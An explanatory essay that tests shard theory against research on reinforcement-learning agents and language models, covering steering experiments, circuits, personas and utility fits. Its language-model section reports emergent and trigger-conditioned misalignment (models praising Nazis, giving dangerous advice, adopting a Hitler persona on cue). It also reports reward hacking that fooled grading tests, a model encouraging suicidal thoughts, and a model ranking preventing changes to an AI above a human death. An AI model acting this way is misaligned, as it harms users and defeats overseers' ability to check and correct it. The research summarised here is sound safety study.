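The maze contains only one kind of object worth finding, so a channel that responds to the cheese might respond to any target. A master's student later extended the work to Heist, a game in which an agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The student trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers and placed each of the four objects in turn at the same position in a maze. The same channels responded to all four, but their level of activation varied with the object. Some channels in the first layer specialised in recognising particular objects, but the later channels that help select a target did not.

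The student then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time.

This counts against the idea that each goal has its own component. If one set of channels pursued the blue key and another the green key, raising all of them equally should have strengthened both pursuits, with no obvious reason for the agent to switch. The student suggested that strongly negative activations mark areas the agent still has to visit, and that they rise toward zero as it collects objects. Raising all the activations at once would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. This doesn't explain why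 lowering the activations leads to the red key, and the student was unsure about that too. Setting the activations for part of the maze to zero made the agent avoid that part, whichever object was there.

The Heist agent still shows contextual activation, because what it pursues depends on how much of the game it seems to have finished. But it lacks a separate set of channels for each target, which makes Turner's prediction of separately adjustable subshards harder to defend. A shard theorist could reply that a shard may be a pattern spread across shared channels, which Chan's wording allows. Someone would then need to show that researchers can change one pattern without disturbing the others. A trained autoencoder might have separated overlapping patterns, but it also yielded no distinct component for each object.

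Heist is also an imperfect test of competing values. During training, the agent never had to choose between the blue and green keys because it needed both, in a fixed order. An agent whose only goal was to finish the game would also pursue them in turn. Such an agent would have no reason to fetch a key in a maze without locks, though, so the preference for blue looks like a learned habit that persists where it is no longer useful. A better test would reward two things separately and make the agent choose between them. The interventions are also open to doubt because some push activations outside their normal range and most of the results come from a single saved copy of the network.

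### Does learned planning conflict with shards?

One reader of the maze research thought the network was too weak to show much about smarter agents, and expected better agents to look more like maximisers with a single goal. They offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that also learns to predict its environment, would produce a mouse that finds the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese can be anywhere. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by a rate above 99%. He also disagreed that the original network was weak, noting that it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, as did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer.

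Small reinforcement-learning networks can learn more than reflexes. *Searching for Goals* summarises work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers did not build in a model of its environment or a procedure for planning. It still learned to plan far ahead by bidirectional search, which works forward from the current position and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

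This is evidence against any version of shard theory that treats agents as collections of simple reflexes. However, Pope and Turner's version already includes a planner that learned influences can direct, and a search procedure could be that planner. The rational agent model also needs search, so finding it doesn't show which model is right. Experiments in Sokoban can't show this either, because the game's only overall objective is to get the boxes onto their targets, which would give an agent with many shards little opportunity to show them.

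Environments where an agent has several needs would be more useful. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents in ForageWorld, where an agent has to explore, remember where food is and stay alive. The agents developed structured exploration, remembered several features of each food patch and planned ahead without a built-in planner. Researchers could vary hunger and danger separately in such an environment and check whether the agent keeps trading food against safety at the same rate. They could then intervene on its activations to try to weaken its pursuit of food without making it worse at avoiding danger.

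## Evidence from language models

Most of a language model's sensitivity to context doesn't come from reward. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and from this it learns to continue a legal contract in one style and a Reddit argument in another. They then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant, using both examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Behaviour that changes with context therefore isn't enough to count as a shard, which must also come from reinforcement. Outsiders also usually can't see which rewards a commercial model received, whereas Turner's group knew what the mouse had been rewarded for.

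The most relevant evidence comes from research on circuits, personas and utility functions. The researchers don't present their results as tests of shard theory, so applying them to the thesis takes some interpretation.

### How a familiar name unlocks an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute model that is easier to interpret, using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped how the active features influence one another, then checked the map by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

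In one of their cases, the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to it. If it is merely continuing a text, it guesses pickleball, but as an assistant it apologises and replies that it has no definite record of him. The map suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Other features push the model to name a sport, but their effect is weaker. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

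Interventions mostly supported this account. Turning on the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply as if it were unsure.

The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no correct answer to give. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer.

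This is a contextually activated influence on a decision, and the competition between naming a sport and declining to answer looks a little like bidding. But it controls whether the model answers and is not a goal the model pursues, so in Chan's terms it is closer to a shard of cognition than to a shard of value.

Its origin is also uncertain. The model learned to decline through fine-tuning, which doesn't always involve reinforcement. For the related case of refusing harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm from text and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general refusal. If so, reinforcement may only connect parts that already exist.

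The evidence for the circuit is incomplete too. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

### Does a bad habit stay where the model learned it?

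Fine-tuning experiments can show whether a new influence stays confined to situations like those that produced it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

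Such a broad effect counts against narrow shards. If training had strengthened a rule such as "when writing Python, leave a security hole", the damage should have appeared in Python and perhaps in other technical work, but a question about gender roles has almost nothing in common with the training examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes further research that produced the effect in three model families, and even with a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest add-on to a network's weights that researchers use. One small change can therefore alter behaviour in many situations.

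The effect still depends on context to some extent. Misaligned answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues then found ways to confine the misalignment almost completely. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They got similar results with code:

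| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The shard model predicts that an unwanted influence will be strong near its training context and almost absent elsewhere, as it was here, whereas an agent with one fixed goal has no obvious reason to become hostile when someone mentions fish.

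However, the cue activates much more than a habit of poisoning fish. When it is present, the model gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives users on unrelated subjects. Although the trigger is narrow, the resulting behaviour is nearly as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. This looks more like a second character that the model adopts in response to the cue than like a juice-shard.

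The cues can also be hard to guess from the training record. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. Many also gave that name when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Turner predicted that an agent's reinforcement history would show which goal is active in which context. The fish and code results suggest that training data can show this, but here the opposite instruction also worked as a trigger, apparently because it shared some words with the original.

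Fine-tuning can have narrow effects even without a special trigger. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples can make models more misaligned in the same subject area while leaving other areas mostly unchanged. For one small Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers about privacy reached 31.2% after training on privacy examples and 13% after training on safety examples. Since fine-tuning can have either narrow or broad effects, a theory of shards would need to predict which will occur.

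Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning is uneven across questions. The original model's activations on a question helped predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. The pattern may therefore depend partly on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

These experiments test whether context activates a behavior, but not whether reinforcement produced it, because the models learned from fixed examples. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking comes closer to testing both. Reward hacking means getting reward by cheating, such as by fooling the tests that grade a program. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to do this in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline and became misaligned more generally. They then trained the model on chat-like prompts using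 reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment then disappeared in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks.

Reward produced both the problem and the partial fix, and the fix worked mainly in situations like those where the team had applied it. Of the fine-tuning results, this one best supports the thesis. But it doesn't show that separate parts of the network controlled the two kinds of behaviour, because a model with one hidden goal could also behave well in chats if it had learned that people checked only chats.

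### Whole characters instead of shards

The second character in the fish experiment suggests another way to describe language models. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people while learning to predict text, and fine-tuning teaches it to play one of them, the assistant. On this view, researchers should look for personas, or whole characters, rather than separate influences. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas".

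Earlier work, including the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, had linked character traits to directions in a model's activations. Researchers can strengthen or weaken these traits much as Turner's group used the cheese vector. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded the average activations for each. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles. The largest dimension ran from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones, and the models' default behaviour lay near the assistant end.

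Pushing activations away from that end made the models more willing to become other characters. Models also drifted away from the assistant when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature, but stayed close to it during coding and practical questions. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a Llama model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis made its replies less harmful. Lu and colleagues concluded that training after the prediction stage "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

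A persona therefore varies with context and influences decisions, as a shard does, but it has a different origin. For one of the three models, Lu's group could also examine the version trained only to predict text, and they found nearly identical dimensions in it. Reinforcement may therefore select among characters that a model can already play. A persona also seems to have its own beliefs and aims, which makes it more like a subagent than a simple learned influence.

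Other work supports treating an assigned role as a unit. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that asking a model to take one party's side in a dilemma shifts its value priorities toward that side. Assigned roles can also be quite stable. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that only 1.9% of the characters GPT-4o played in simulated conversations changed their values by a strict measure, although the simulations distorted the mix of values across the population.

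The persona view also has limits. Lu and colleagues found their persona dimensions by instructing models to play roles, which favours finding differences between roles. In ordinary assistant replies, these dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply, but some could reflect influences smaller than a persona. The "can't answer" circuit, for example, changes what the assistant does without changing its persona.

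### One utility function for every task?

The strongest evidence for the rational agent model comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave 23 language models many choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then looked for a single set of utilities that could explain its choices.

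Their method allows for inconsistency by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. In a made-up example where x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%. If the averages are equal, it gives 50%.

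The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The team tested the utility function on choices and assigned utilities only to outcomes, with no term for the situation, so the usual objection that a utility function can fit any behaviour is weaker here.

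But nearly all the choices came from the same kind of question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note that the preferences had stayed coherent when Mazeika's group changed the phrasing, the language or the labels on the options. Their experiments suggest that the task matters much more than the wording. They had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. For one Llama model's judgments of countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

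In their version of the utility experiment, the broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the trade-offs were less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times higher in one task than in another. For example, in a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

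This is evidence that context affects what models appear to value, even when the available outcomes are the same. It fits the shard thesis better than a single set of exchange rates would. But the model may instead be predicting what a student or a Reddit user would want it to write. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its beliefs about the user's expectations. They also think the differences come mainly from text prediction, which would not meet the reinforcement condition.

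Making models larger may not remove this dependence on the task. Of the five models tested, the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes it harder to infer from *Utility Engineering* that larger models are approaching one utility function for everything they do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers a compromise in which a model has a core set of values but expresses them differently depending on the situation and the path its reasoning takes.

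A more basic question is whether the fitted preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models were able to do better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

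This counts against a single utility function guiding all of a model's behaviour. A shard theorist could say that answering preference questions activates one set of influences and writing a grant abstract activates another. But the preferences might equally be a pattern in how models answer such questions, with no connection to any goal. The effect of promising to fund something harmful is more suggestive. The work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which links a contextual influence to likely training history. But nobody outside the companies can check what the models' actual rewards were.

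Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also found inconsistency when models predict other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, they tested six models' numerical judgments about flights, flats and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce them. This is weaker evidence about the models' own values, since the models were judging for someone else.

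### Will more reasoning make models coherent?

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, participants discussed what this means for Chan's nine theses. The contributor who wrote the most detailed reply argued that shard theory describes animals and current language models fairly well, and adult humans less well. The contributor thought current models neither maximise one goal nor treat reward as their aim, but expected both to change by default as models became more intelligent and reflected more on their own goals. The contributor therefore thought the theory was a poor guide to aligning future systems.

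The person who started the discussion replied that shard theory itself predicts that strategic shards will take over, and wasn't sure whether the theory was meant to hold only until then. Another suggestion was to connect shards with research on personas.

There is little direct evidence on reflection. Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason briefly before each choice, but the task still affected the result, and they saw the same general patterns when the models had to answer immediately. A few paragraphs of reasoning therefore don't seem to make a model consistent across tasks, but the contributor meant a system that notices conflicts among its goals and resolves them.

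Written reasoning may also become less useful for following such a change. Lindsey (December 2026) warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking without showing it in their output. Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. Researchers would have to examine activations to look for shards in such models.

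Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. These changes make it less likely that someone will soon produce a full list of a large model's parts and their goals, but they are not evidence against shards.

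Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that deciding where one circuit ends and another begins is a central unsolved problem, and proposes looking for computations that training preserves or removes together. This resembles the proposal to find shards in recurring reward-driven updates. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) offers the more optimistic working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. If this is right, a shard theorist would still need to find which neurons act together in pursuit of a goal, and whether reward brought them together.
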